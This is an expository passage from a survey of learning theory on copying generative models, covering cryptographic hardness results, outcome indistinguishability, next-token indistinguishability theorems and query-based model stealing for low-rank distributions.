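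"Unique" means that every message has exactly one valid signature. Without such a condition, some messages might have many more valid signatures than others, so signing random messages would then not give a uniform sample of the valid pairs.

For the two-variable clauses, the learner can find the rule by starting with every possible clause and crossing out each one that some sample violates. After polynomially many samples, the remaining clauses accept nearly all genuine solutions and nothing else. The learner can then recognize solutions almost perfectly, but it still has no efficient way to produce a new one.

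This hardness has a sharp limit. De and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to generate solutions of a single halfspace in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Their algorithm for DNF formulas, which accept a string if it meets every condition on at least one of s lists, takes time n^{O(log(s/ε))}, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

### Ising models with known parameters

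In an Ising model, each of n spins is +1 or −1, and a configuration x has probability proportional to

exp(½ Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢxᵢ)

The number Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly spins i and j tend to agree or disagree, and hᵢ biases spin i up or down. Risteski and Vuong build Ising models whose typical configurations contain signed messages.

The building block is a NAND gate, whose output is false only when both inputs are true. Any Boolean circuit can be made of such gates. If a and b are the input spins and c is the output spin, with +1 for true, define

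A = −ab − 2c(a + b) + a + b + 2c

A is 3 when c is the correct output and at most −1 otherwise. For example, with a = b = 1, A is 3 for c = −1 and −1 for c = 1. A contains only single spins and products of two spins, so it fits the form of an Ising model.

The whole model adds up the expressions for all the gates of the verification circuit and multiplies the sum by a large number w. Each gate with a wrong output makes a configuration less likely by a factor of at least e^(4w). Further terms push the public-key spins to their proper values and the circuit's output to "accept". With m spins and w = m, all invalid configurations together have a probability below about 0.28^m, so almost every sample is a correct record of the circuit accepting a signed message. Anyone can compute the parameters from the public key, so giving them to the learner doesn't help it forge signatures.

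This first model has very strong interactions, so its hardness might look like an extreme case. Risteski and Vuong remove the strong interactions by replacing each spin with a large group of spins. The r spins in the core of each group attract each other weakly, with strength β/r. If β is below 1, up and down spins roughly balance in an isolated group. If β is above 1, the group settles into a mostly-up or mostly-down state, and its majority direction can represent a single spin.

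Learning to sample from the model as a whole can also become hard once its spectral width, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix J minus the smallest, exceeds 1. Earlier algorithms learn to sample efficiently when the width is below 1. For any limit above 1, even 1.001, Risteski and Vuong construct models within that limit that no efficient learner can sample from. The total interaction on each spin in these models stays bounded, so other known algorithms can easily recover the parameters from samples, even though generating new samples is hard.

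The construction produces enormous models, though. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a circuit with m spins becomes a model with m⁹w³ spins, or about 10^36 when m = w = 1,000. The theorem locates a threshold for arbitrarily large models but gives no estimate of how hard a model of practical size would be.

### Repeat a message or invent one

Risteski and Vuong prove that, except with a tiny probability, the output of a learner trained on samples from one of these models either carries a message that was already in the training data or belongs to a set of configurations that the true model almost never produces. They call the first outcome memorization and the second hallucination.

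Memorization here means reusing messages from the training examples. The learner can still output configurations that differ from every example, because the signature scheme, due to Waters, gives each message many valid signatures, and anyone with one of them can compute others without the secret key.

An efficient test can detect both failures. It reads the public key from the training samples by majority vote, decodes the message and signature from the learner's output, verifies the signature, and checks whether the message is new. To pass this test, a copy would have to produce a valid signature on a new message, which would be a forgery.

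The same reasoning rules out an easier task called sample amplification, in which an algorithm turns k samples into a slightly larger set that looks like fresh draws. A convincing set of k + 1 samples would contain k + 1 different signed messages, so at least one would be new.

The result depends on what counts as new. In these models, a new message requires a new signature, which only the owner of the secret key can produce. The theorem doesn't show that the same tradeoff applies to generators of ordinary text or images, because their valid outputs need not contain anything like a signature.

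### Which tools are enough for generation

Some classes of rules come with useful algorithms, and one can ask which of these are enough to make generation learnable. De and colleagues combine three kinds:

- an online learner, which predicts labels one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and makes only polynomially many mistakes
- algorithms that approximately sample and count the solutions of any known rule in the class
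- a learner that uses only statistical queries

Ordinary learning doesn't help much with generation when solutions are extremely rare. If one string in 2^100 is a solution, a rule that rejects every string is almost always right but can't be used to generate solutions. De and colleagues therefore start with a "densifier", which finds a region that contains nearly all the solutions and isn't too much larger than the set of solutions. If one string in 1,000 in that region is a solution, the statistical query learner has enough solutions to learn from. The final sampler draws strings from the region and keeps those that the learned rule accepts, which takes about 1,000 attempts per output.

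*PAC Learning to Sample* shows that the online learner is not always necessary. Its counterexample uses the tree from the pseudorandom function construction. Each string contains the path to a leaf and, wherever that path turns left, the value at the branch on the right. In the toy tree with key 10, the string for leaf 00 is 001110, which is the path 00 followed by the right-hand values 11 and 10. Those values are enough to compute every leaf further to the right, but they do not reveal the leaves to the left. The solutions are the strings whose leaf value ends in 1.

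A learner given random solutions keeps the leftmost one and uses it to generate strings for random leaves further right, discarding any strings that are not solutions. With 999 samples, it misses about 0.1 percent of the solutions on average. In an online game, however, the adversary can present the rightmost leaf first and move left. Each string then gives an efficient learner no useful information about the next label, so the learner is wrong about half the time. A distribution built from a pseudorandom function can therefore be easy to copy if the samples reveal the right intermediate values.

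Another algorithm in *PAC Learning to Sample* replaces the online learner with a search for any rule in the class that fits a given set of labelled examples. It starts with a rule that accepts all the true samples but is probably much too broad. Random strings that such a broad rule accepts are almost all non-solutions, so the algorithm labels them as negative examples and searches for a new rule that fits all the examples so far. It keeps only the strings that both rules accept. Each round at least halves the set of remaining strings while losing very few true solutions, and the algorithm needs at most n rounds. It must be able to sample from intersections of up to n rules, though a search method that needs fewer negative examples reduces this number.

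Unique signatures show that this drawback is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose each rule is described by a public key p and a seed s. The rule always accepts all valid message–signature pairs for p, marked with a string of zeros. If s does not generate p, the rule also accepts all invalid pairs, marked with s.

Given the description, sampling is easy whether or not s generates p. If it does, s also gives the secret key, so the sampler can sign random messages. If it doesn't, every possible pair appears exactly once, so the sampler can pick a pair at random and add the right mark. But a learner that sees only valid pairs knows p and not its seed. Its search will return some other seed, and so a rule that accepts mostly invalid pairs. Intersecting two rules with different wrong seeds leaves exactly the valid pairs, and sampling from those would mean forging signatures. According to *PAC Learning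 to Sample*, GPT-6 Astra found this construction in October 2026, and people produced the paper's other ideas.

### What becomes learnable without one-way functions

Theorem 17 says that copying is hard if one-way functions exist. A converse also holds, at least for models with randomly chosen keys.

Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that, if there are no one-way functions, every efficient function has a distributional inverter. This is an efficient algorithm that takes the function's output on a random input and returns a nearly uniform choice among all the inputs that lead to that output. (Strictly, the inverter is only sure to work for infinitely many input lengths.)

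Suppose a known procedure picks a random key k, and a generator G_k turns random bits into samples. Let F be the function that maps the key and the random bits for many samples to those samples. The copier applies the inverter for F to the samples it has received, obtains some key k′, and uses G_k′ as its copy.

The key k′ may differ from k, but the two generators will almost always have similar distributions. With enough samples, some method, possibly a very slow one, identifies the original distribution to within a total variation distance ε with probability 99 percent. Given the samples, k′ has nearly the same distribution as the real key, so the method's answer is also within ε of G_k′ about 99 percent of the time. When the answer is within ε of both generators, they are within 2ε of each other. The proof requires only that the slow method exists, so the copier never has to run it.

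The proof of Theorem 17 also works with a random key. Together with the converse, this means that some randomly keyed generators are hard to copy, even with enough samples, if and only if one-way functions exist. Xiao's related result turns a general method for learning generators into a method for inverting efficient circuits. The converse does not guarantee a copier that succeeds for every key, which the 1994 definition requires. Even if one-way functions did not exist, rare keys might still produce distributions that no efficient algorithm can copy.

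### What each theorem assumes

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Pairs from a pseudorandom function (Kearns and colleagues) | One-way functions exist |
| A class that is easy to generate and hard to learn online (*PAC Learning to Sample*) | One-way functions exist (for the online part only) |
| Solutions of three simple kinds of rule (De and colleagues) | Unique signatures that resist even subexponential-time forgers |
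| Searching for a consistent rule is not enough (*PAC Learning to Sample*) | Unique signatures that stay secure when the forger sees random signed messages |
| Ising models just above the threshold (Risteski and Vuong) | The computational Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in groups with pairings |

The existence of one-way functions is the safest of these assumptions, because the others imply it. For example, the map from seed to public key in any secure signature scheme is one-way, since anyone who found a seed that produces the public key could forge signatures. Cryptographers also have many unrelated candidates for one-way functions, and the theorem holds if even one of them is one-way.

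The Diffie–Hellman problem is to compute g^(ab) given only g, g^a and g^b. A pairing is an extra operation on the group that lets anyone verify Waters's signatures. Risteski and Vuong show that other signature schemes would also work, but the ones they name use pairings too. The known unique signature schemes also depend on problems from number theory. A large quantum computer could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem and factor large numbers, so it would break the assumptions behind the Ising result, the hidden coins and the prime-factor sentences. Lattice problems such as LWE have no known efficient quantum algorithm.

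The newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are based mostly on lattice problems, and they include signature schemes. If any one of those schemes is secure, one-way functions exist and Theorem 17 holds, even if factoring and the Diffie–Hellman problem turn out to be easy to solve.

The signature-based theorems are more vulnerable, but they might still hold after a serious practical attack on pairings or on the number theory behind unique signatures. An attack that cuts the work from 2^n to 2^(n/2) steps can make a deployed key unsafe, but the work still grows exponentially, and users can restore the old level of security by doubling n. An attack would undermine the Ising theorem only if it solved the Diffie–Hellman problem in polynomial time in the groups the construction uses. The result about simple rules relies on a stronger assumption, so a subexponential attack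 on unique signatures would be enough to weaken it.

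## Judging a copy with limited computation

Suppose the original outputs pseudorandom pairs (x, f_k(x)) with 128 bits in each half, and a copier ignores the samples and outputs 256 coin flips. The original can produce only 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, and coin flips almost never hit one of them, so the total variation distance is 1 − 2^−128, almost the maximum. Yet no efficient test that lacks the key k can tell the two apart. The original always gives the same value for the same x, and coin flips don't, but a test would need about 2^64 strings before it could expect to see any x twice.

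Whether this copier has failed depends on who checks the copy. Someone with the key can reject its coin flips after one string, but anyone else with limited computation can't distinguish them from the original's output, even though the copier learned nothing. If the original produces signed messages instead, anyone can check the signatures and reject coin flips at once. So if a copy only has to pass efficient tests that lack the key, the pseudorandom pairs become trivial to copy, while the signed messages stay as hard to copy as before.

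### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a standard of this kind for predictions. Nature picks an individual i, such as a patient, and an outcome of 1 or 0, such as whether the patient survives for five years. The outcome is 1 with probability p\*(i), which no one observes. A predictor assigns its own probability p(i), and flipping a coin with that bias gives a simulated outcome. For copying, we can think of the individual as a prompt, Nature as the original model, and the outcome as a yes-or-no answer.

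A distinguisher A takes an individual and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. Its advantage is the difference between how often it accepts real outcomes and how often it accepts simulated ones. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, if every A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A accepts (i, real outcome)] − Pr[A accepts (i, simulated outcome)]| ≤ ε

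The individuals come from the same distribution in both cases, so the definition tests only the outcomes.

Suppose the original always answers yes to half of the prompts and no to the other half, but no efficient algorithm can work out which prompts get which answer. A predictor that gives every prompt a probability of 1/2 is wrong by 1/2 on each one, yet no efficient distinguisher has a noticeable advantage in telling answers sampled from it apart from the original's. Dwork and colleagues regard this predictor as the best computationally feasible understanding of Nature.

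They compare the distinguisher to a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes, and it can have one of four levels of access to the program:

- no access, so that it sees only the files
- sample access, which adds the program's prediction for each patient in the files
- oracle access, which lets the board ask for predictions about any other patients too
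- code access, which lets it read the program itself

Distinguishers that see the copy's predicted probabilities can catch a bad copy that they would otherwise miss. Suppose the original answers yes with probability 0.5 to every prompt. The copy assigns yes a probability of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, in a pattern too complicated for the distinguishers to recognize. If they see only the prompts and answers, the copy looks right, because it says yes half the time on average in every group of prompts they can pick out. A distinguisher that also sees the predictions can accept whenever the prediction is 0.9 and the answer is yes. It then accepts 45 percent of the copy's answers but only 25 percent of the original's.

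In general, passing with no access means that the predictor's average prediction is right in every group the distinguishers can recognize. Passing with sample access also requires calibration within each group, so about 90 percent of the cases in a group with a prediction of 0.9 must turn out to be yes. More access does not help the distinguishers reject the predictor that always returns 1/2, because neither its predictions nor its code contain any information about the original.

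### Using a distinguisher to correct the copy

Dwork and colleagues show how to build an indistinguishable predictor by repeated correction. The learner starts with a probability of 1/2 for every prompt and searches the class for a distinguisher with an advantage above ε. If there is none, it stops. Otherwise, it uses the distinguisher to correct the predictor and searches again.

For a distinguisher A, let δ(i) be 1 if A accepts only a yes to prompt i, −1 if it accepts only a no, and 0 if the answer makes no difference. Let Δ be A's acceptance rate on real answers minus its rate on simulated ones. The correction is

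new p(i) = p(i) + (Δ/2) × δ(i)

with anything below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit.

For example, suppose half of the prompts are about mathematics, and the original answers yes to those with probability 0.9 and to the others with probability 0.3. The copy starts with every p(i) at 0.5. A distinguisher that accepts only yes answers to mathematical prompts accepts 45 percent of real cases and 25 percent of simulated ones, so Δ is 0.2. The correction raises the copy's probability on mathematical prompts from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged. The average squared error, E[(p\*(i) − p(i))²], falls from 0.1 to 0.065.

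Each further correction with this distinguisher closes a quarter of the remaining gap. If ε is 0.05, the learner stops using the distinguisher after five corrections, when the copy's probability is about 0.805 and the advantage is just under 0.05. For the other prompts, three corrections with a similar distinguisher lower the copy's probability to about 0.38.

The squared error limits the number of corrections, even though the learner can't compute it without knowing p\*. The advantage Δ equals the average of (p\*(i) − p(i)) × δ(i). Expanding the square shows that each correction subtracts Δ² from the squared error and adds back at most Δ²/4, so the error falls by at least 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. If a correction pushes a probability outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back into the range can't increase the error. The learner starts with every p(i) at 1/2, where the squared error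 is at most 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 133 when ε is 0.05.

This limit doesn't depend on how complicated the original is. In the example, the original might be deterministic and answer no to a fixed tenth of the mathematical prompts, chosen by a pseudorandom function. The corrections would be the same, so the copy's probability would still approach 0.9, and the copier would never learn which prompts get a no.

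Finding a distinguisher that succeeds can be slow, though, because it may require trying every candidate. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, report that the number of examples the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. The search can therefore take too much computation even when the learner has enough examples.

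### How strong the distinguishers can be

The corrected predictor contains every distinguisher the learner used, so stronger distinguishers lead to larger copies. For distinguishers of size s with either no access or sample access, each correction adds about 2s gates, and the final copy has size of order s/ε².

With oracle access, a distinguisher may query the current copy q times, so the next copy must include about 2q copies of the current one. The bound becomes s × q^(O(1/ε²)), which is roughly 10^300 times s for 100 queries and 133 corrections. With code access, the bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε² if the distinguishers can run longer as the code grows.

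Some of this growth is unavoidable, as Dwork and colleagues show with a series of increasingly hard question types. Anyone who can answer questions of one type can use those answers to solve questions of the next. A distinguisher for the hardest questions can therefore work out the correct answers by querying the copy on easier ones. If the copy passes the test for every type, it must be able to solve the hardest questions, even though every distinguisher is fast.

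In one version, the questions are about counting cliques, which are groups of k points in a network that are all connected to one another. If counting them takes time n^(Ω(k)) in a network of n points, the copy needs nearly that long too, even when ε is as large as 1/(100k). Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm, because querying it allows much stronger tests than examining past predictions.

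Their auditors can query the copy freely, but they see real outcomes only for random individuals. Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023), in *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, consider distinguishers that can also choose which of the original's answers to check. For each prompt, there can be a distinguisher that asks for the answer to that prompt and accepts if it is yes. The copy can satisfy all of these distinguishers with a tolerance below 1/2 only if it favours the right answer on every prompt. In the worst case, the learner would have to ask the original about every possible prompt.

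Even when prompts are random, the copy can't be much smaller than the distinguishers. Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold show that for any size W that isn't close to exponential in n, there is a function on n-bit strings that no model of size W can imitate. A distinguisher only about n times larger than W (ignoring logarithms) can contain the function and check whether the answer is right, which gives it an advantage of more than 1/3 against every such model.

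The proof is a counting argument. If we draw the function at random from a suitable family, the chance that a given model answers correctly on two-thirds of the inputs is so small that the sum of these chances over all models of size W is below 1. So the family contains at least one function for which no model of size W answers correctly on two-thirds of the inputs.

Pseudorandom functions, by contrast, can fool distinguishers much larger than themselves, but they only have to look like random functions, while a copier has to imitate one particular function. The coin-flip copier fails for the same reason once the class of distinguishers includes every circuit large enough to compute f_k, because one of those circuits has the key built in and rejects the coin flips. A small copy with the key built in also exists and passes this test, but no efficient learner can find it.

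Satisfying a class of distinguishers can require learning the rules they check. Suppose the original labels strings by some rule, and the class contains a distinguisher for each possible rule that accepts when the label follows that rule. The distinguisher for the true rule accepts every label from the original. If it accepts all but a fraction ε of the copy's labels, then rounding the copy's predicted probabilities to 0 or 1 gives the correct label for all but a fraction 2ε of strings. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the rules, none can produce a copy that satisfies all of the distinguishers.

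### From yes-or-no answers to text

Cao and Vempala prove a similar result for next-token training. Each distinguisher receives a prefix of a real document and the next k tokens, which come from either the original or the copy. Its advantage is an average over all positions in the document.

Suppose a distinguisher that detects ungrammatical text flags 30 percent of the copy's ten-token passages and none of the original's. To correct the copy, we multiply the probability of every flagged passage by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The copy then produces flagged passages about 24 percent of the time.

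The correction can't apply to overlapping passages at once, so Cao and Vempala divide the document into consecutive blocks of k tokens, using whichever of the k possible starting points gives the largest advantage. For a distinguisher with advantage α and documents of n tokens, correcting these blocks reduces the KL divergence by at least α²n/(4k). In the grammar example, with documents of 1,000 tokens, the reduction is at least 2.25.

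A model that gives every token the same probability has a KL divergence of at most n log V, where n is the document length in tokens and V is the vocabulary size. At most 4k(log V)/ε² corrections can therefore have an advantage above ε, where k is the window length, however long the documents are. With ten-token windows, ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 43,000 corrections.

Ordinary training doesn't use distinguishers, but the same argument applies. Suppose a distinguisher has an advantage above ε against the best recurrent network of a certain size (a recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory). A slightly larger network could include the distinguisher and the correction, which would lower its loss per token by more than ε²/(4k). So if the best slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than that, no such distinguisher exists. Since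 the loss can't fall below zero, only a limited number of sizes can be followed by a large drop. A size chosen at random from a long enough range avoids those sizes with probability at least 0.9.

This leads to Cao and Vempala's theorem. For a fixed vocabulary, minimizing next-token loss at two neighbouring sizes is enough, with that probability, to produce a network that no distinguisher of size ℓ can tell from the original with an advantage above ε. The network has size

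O(k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴)

which doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

Because the standard averages over positions, it gives little weight to rare but important errors. A copy could write 999 perfect tokens and always get the last one wrong, perhaps because that token is the answer to a calculation. Only ten of the ten-token windows in each document would include the error, so the advantage would be at most 0.01. To rule out such a copy, ε must be below k/n, and the size bound then grows with the fourth power of the document length.

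A copy can also meet the standard with a KL divergence too large to guarantee much about whole documents. Cao and Vempala show that the advantage of a k-token distinguisher is at most √(kD/(2n)), where D is the KL divergence and n is the document length in tokens. For ten-token windows, 1,000-token documents and a divergence of 1, this bound is only about 0.07.

The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss for its size, but gives no method for finding it. If noisy parity is hard, for example, no efficient training method can find a fast network that does nearly as well as the two-track automaton. The theorem also uses the exact average loss over the original's distribution, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many samples a real learner would need.

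The network can also be slow to run. To correct the next token, the network in the proof adds up probabilities over every possible continuation of k tokens. With k = 10 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 continuations. For binary tokens, the bound on running time is τ(k2^k)^(O(k/ε²)), where τ is the distinguishers' running time. Cao and Vempala think that exponential running time is unavoidable for some distributions, such as numbers followed by their prime factors, which a polynomial-size distinguisher can check.

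*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm by using a more limited class of distinguishers. The learner reads the tokens so far, outputs probabilities for the next token, and then sees that token. The tokens can follow any pattern, even one chosen by an adversary. In one example, a frozen Transformer turns the text so far into a list of numbers called features. Each distinguisher scores every possible next token with a weighted sum of the features. It then compares the average score of the real tokens with the average score that the learner's probabilities predict.

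There are infinitely many choices of weights, but the algorithm doesn't have to search through them. After T tokens, the difference between the two averages is at most

4 × (size of the weights) × (size of the features)/√T

If both sizes are 1, the difference is at most 0.04 after 10,000 tokens and 0.004 after a million. The time per step grows polynomially with the vocabulary size and only logarithmically with the number of tokens seen. Earlier efficient methods handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the distinguishers one by one.

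Farina and Perdomo point out that the method doesn't guarantee a small statistical distance. For instance, the learner can pass every test and still miss a parity if none of the features carries information about it. The guarantee covers predictions the learner makes while it sees the real text, but not a finished copy that writes 1,000 tokens by itself and has to continue from its own mistakes.

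### A judge who shares a secret with the original

*Learning to Impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum, 2006) studies a judge who knows more than the copier. Alice and Bob share a random secret, and Bob sends Alice messages that depend on it. Eve reads the messages and knows which algorithms Alice and Bob use, but doesn't know the secret. At some point, she must take Bob's place and send a next message that Alice will accept as his. Formally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distribution of Eve's message must be within total variation distance ε of the distribution that Alice expects, given the secret and the messages so far.

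With unlimited computing time, Eve can list the secrets that fit the messages she has seen. If almost all of them give nearly the same distribution for the next message, she can imitate Bob without knowing which secret is correct. Otherwise, she will probably learn something about the secret from the next message, and its entropy will fall by a certain amount on average. Since the entropy can't fall below zero, she can be unready to impersonate Bob in only a limited number of rounds.

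Naor and Rothblum show that for a secret of b bits, Eve needs at most on the order of b/(ε²δ²) messages, and for some Bobs she needs at least on the order of b/ε + 1/δ. With a 128-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, these bounds are about 1.3 million and 1,300 messages, up to constant factors. Eve can't decide in advance when to stop, because Bob might send the same message for the first 1,000 rounds and only then start using the secret.

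As with copying randomly keyed generators, an efficient Eve can impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist. If they exist, Bob can send pseudorandom pairs, which Alice checks with the key. If they don't exist, an efficient Eve can do almost as well as an Eve with unlimited time. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, later improved the result for this case with a learner that doesn't need to know the algorithms that produce the messages.

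The proof also shows that the coin-flip puzzle depends on one-way functions. Goldreich had already proved that one-way functions exist if and only if there are two efficiently generated distributions that are far apart but that no efficient test can distinguish. Naor and Rothblum show that even a small gap between the distance and what efficient tests can detect is enough. If two efficiently generated distributions are at distance ε and no efficient test has an advantage close to ε, then one-way functions exist. So if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient test could detect almost all of the distance between two such distributions.

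### Usefulness to a buyer and fidelity to the source

One way to measure the theft of a model is by how useful the copy is to a buyer. By this measure, a limited class of distinguishers is the right standard, because a difference that no buyer can detect doesn't reduce the copy's value. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work showing that outcome indistinguishability also leads to low prediction error under many measures of error at once. A buyer who makes decisions from the copy's predictions would then do about as well as the class of distinguishers allows.

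A buyer may also care about some errors much more than others. Hu, Peale and Reingold give the example of a self-driving car detecting obstructions. An overall error rate of 1 percent could be harmless if the errors involve leaves, but disastrous if they all involve parked vehicles. If the distinguishers check for large obstructions, a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one where both figures are 0.1. Concentrating on the errors that matter most can also reduce the data the copier needs.

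The usefulness view is wrong if the distinguishers omit something the buyer will later rely on. Suppose a door opens only for a correct pair (x, f_k(x)). A buyer without the key can't tell the coin-flip copy from the original before paying, but the copy won't open the door. Much of what people want from a language model is easier to check. A program passes its tests or fails them, and people usually discover a wrong answer to a calculation. These outputs are closer to signed messages than to pseudorandom pairs, so a copier can't satisfy buyers with random output.

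The alternative is to measure theft by how faithful the copy is to its source. The coin-flip copier is the best argument for this view, because it passes every efficient test without the key and has taken nothing from the original. Dwork and colleagues note that their method can produce a model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold make a related distinction between indistinguishability and "truthfulness", which means having a certain global property exactly. For example, an efficient test can't tell a pseudorandom function from a random permutation, but someone who has to reverse the mapping needs every output to have exactly one input.

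A model's owner may also have private information that allows a stronger test, as Alice does. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how a developer can use its own training data to test whether someone else trained a model, or generated a text, independently of the developer's model. The tests need either a large amount of text or the retraining of several models. They also measure origin rather than quality, so a poor copy could fail the test for independence while a good model with a separate origin passed.

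Some tests can already tell language models apart without private information, using output that buyers rarely care about. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the sequences of integers they write. It also describes an earlier method, FLIPS, which prompts a model for a sequence made up of two symbols and applies standard tests of randomness to it. From a single answer, FLIPS identifies the right one of 237 models and configurations less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for guessing. These methods work because language models are bad at producing random sequences, and different models are bad at it in different ways. A copy that matched the original's useful answers but not these patterns could satisfy every buyer and still fail a fidelity test that anyone can run.

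## How choosing the prefix makes low-rank models learnable

Noisy parity, which is hard to learn from passive samples, is easy for a copier that can choose prefixes. The correct label of a string with a single 1 shows whether that position is in the secret set, and a majority vote over repeated queries corrects for the noise. In the running example, with 99 bits and 10 percent noise, the majority of 15 independent answers is wrong with probability about 0.00003. Testing all 99 positions this way takes 1,485 queries, and the chance of any mistake is about 0.3 percent.

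Random prefixes would also work. The copier could pick 110 random 99-bit strings, take the majority of 15 answers for each, and solve the resulting equations by Gaussian elimination, which works because the labels are almost certainly all correct. Choosing the prefix helps because the copier can return to the same one and average out the errors. A copier with passive samples would need around 10^15 of them before it could expect any 99-bit string to appear twice.

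This method is specific to noisy parity. Kakade and colleagues, who describe a version of it, asked whether conditional samples make every HMM easy to learn. The answer is yes, and the proof covers a broader class, low-rank distributions. The class has to be restricted in some way, because pairs from a pseudorandom function stay hard to copy even when the copier chooses the first half of each pair.

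### The rank of a distribution

For each length t, a distribution over strings defines a table with a column for every prefix of length t and a row for every way of completing the string. Each entry is the probability of that completion given that prefix. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others, where weights may be negative. A distribution has rank at most S if all of its tables do.

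The tables are too large to write down. Halfway through a 100-bit string, the table has 2^50 rows and 2^50 columns. But if its rank is 2, two well-chosen columns and a pair of weights for each prefix describe all of it.

An HMM with S hidden states has rank at most S. Once we know the current state, the earlier symbols tell us nothing more about the future, so

P(f | h) = Σₛ P(f | state s) × P(state s | h)

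for any prefix h and completion f. Every column is therefore a weighted sum of the same S lists, one for each state. The rank can also be much smaller than the number of states. The HMM for noisy parity has 400 states, but the future depends only on whether the secret positions so far contain an odd or an even number of ones. Each table has at most two different columns, so the rank is 2. Kakade and colleagues note that the gap can be exponential, because the weights in an HMM are probabilities, while the definition of rank allows negative weights.

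Pseudorandom pairs, by contrast, have very high rank. After the first half x, the second half is certain to be f_k(x), so each column has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Columns with the 1 in different rows are linearly independent, so the rank equals the number of different values f_k takes. A random function on 128-bit strings takes about 2 × 10^38 different values. A pseudorandom function must also take far too many to list, because otherwise frequent repeats would distinguish it from a random function.

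### From automata to distributions

This work is modeled on Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987, which learns a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The learner can choose any string and find out whether the automaton accepts it. It records in a table whether the automaton accepts each combination of a few prefixes (the columns) and a few endings (the rows). Prefixes with identical columns may well lead to the same state, so the learner treats them as one state and builds its own machine. If this machine gets a string wrong, the learner uses that string to find a new ending that separates two of the merged prefixes. Each such correction adds a state, so the number of states in the automaton limits the number of corrections.

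Kakade and colleagues adapt the method to distributions by recording probabilities and looking for columns that are weighted sums of others instead of columns that are identical. Their first algorithm assumes an oracle that returns the exact probability of any completion after any prefix. A logit oracle can supply these probabilities.

For each length, the learner keeps a small table of prefixes and completions, starting with one of each. It solves linear equations to find how weights on the prefixes of one length become weights on the prefixes of the next, and uses the solution to predict the probability of any string. It draws strings from the original and compares its predictions with the exact probabilities. A wrong prediction leads the learner to a new prefix whose column is not a weighted sum of the old ones, and to a completion that reveals the difference. Adding them raises the rank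 of one table by one. If the original has rank r and length T, this can happen at most rT times.

In the noisy parity example, the learner starts with the all-zero prefix at each length, so it treats every string as if its parity were even. It soon makes a wrong prediction on a string with odd parity. One more prefix at each length is enough to represent the strings with odd parity.

The resulting theorem covers every low-rank distribution over bit strings. The running time is polynomial in the rank, the length, the inverse of the permitted total variation distance, and the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

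### Samples instead of exact probabilities

Conditional samples give only estimates of these probabilities, and solving linear equations can greatly magnify the errors when the columns are almost the same. In noisy parity, every 50-bit completion of a 50-bit prefix has probability around 10^−15 or less, so the columns for odd and even prefixes differ by only about 10^−15 in each entry.

Kakade and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each row by its completion's average probability. The copier can estimate these ratios without seeing the same completion twice, because it can estimate the probability of each successive bit and multiply the results. In noisy parity, the ratio is 1.8 if the completion ends with the correct label for the prefix and 0.2 if it ends with the wrong one. After rescaling, the odd and even columns are easy to tell apart.

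Their second theorem applies when a similar rescaling works for the distribution as a whole. The measure of how well it works is called fidelity. Let p_h be the column for prefix h, and let D be the diagonal matrix of each completion's average probability over a set of basis prefixes. A distribution has high fidelity if, for some small basis at every length, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of

D^(−1/2) E[p_h p_hᵀ] D^(−1/2)

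is not too close to zero, where E averages over prefixes drawn from the original. Each nonzero eigenvalue measures how strongly the future varies with the prefix in one independent direction. High fidelity means that every direction in which the future varies at all shows up clearly in typical samples.

The number of queries is polynomial in the inverse of the fidelity. Noisy parity has a fidelity of at least (1 − 2η)²/2, or 0.32 when the noise rate η is 10 percent, regardless of string length. The HMMs that Hsu and colleagues' spectral method can learn from passive samples also have high fidelity, as long as the relevant singular value is not too small.

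Other simple distributions have very low fidelity. Suppose a model writes 40 random bits, then 60 ones if those bits match a secret password, or 60 more random bits if they don't. This distribution has rank 2, but the password affects the later bits so rarely that the fidelity shrinks exponentially with the password's length, and the theorem gives no useful bound. The low fidelity should not matter, though, because a copy that always wrote 100 random bits would be within a total variation distance of 10^−12 of the original.

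Kakade and colleagues believed that the dependence on fidelity was unnecessary in general. The natural proof approach is to drop directions in which the future hardly varies, but they could not show that what remained would still have low rank. They left open whether conditional samples are enough to learn every low-rank distribution efficiently.

### A small set of prefixes

Liu and Moitra solved the problem in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024). Their algorithm represents the original model by a few prefixes at each length. The probability distributions over what follows these prefixes can be combined to give the distribution over what follows almost any other prefix.

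The two-state HMM from the discussion of spectral methods shows how this works. It emits *a* with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.2 in the other, and otherwise emits *b*. The copier can't see the states, but it can submit each two-symbol prefix many times and count how often *a* comes next.

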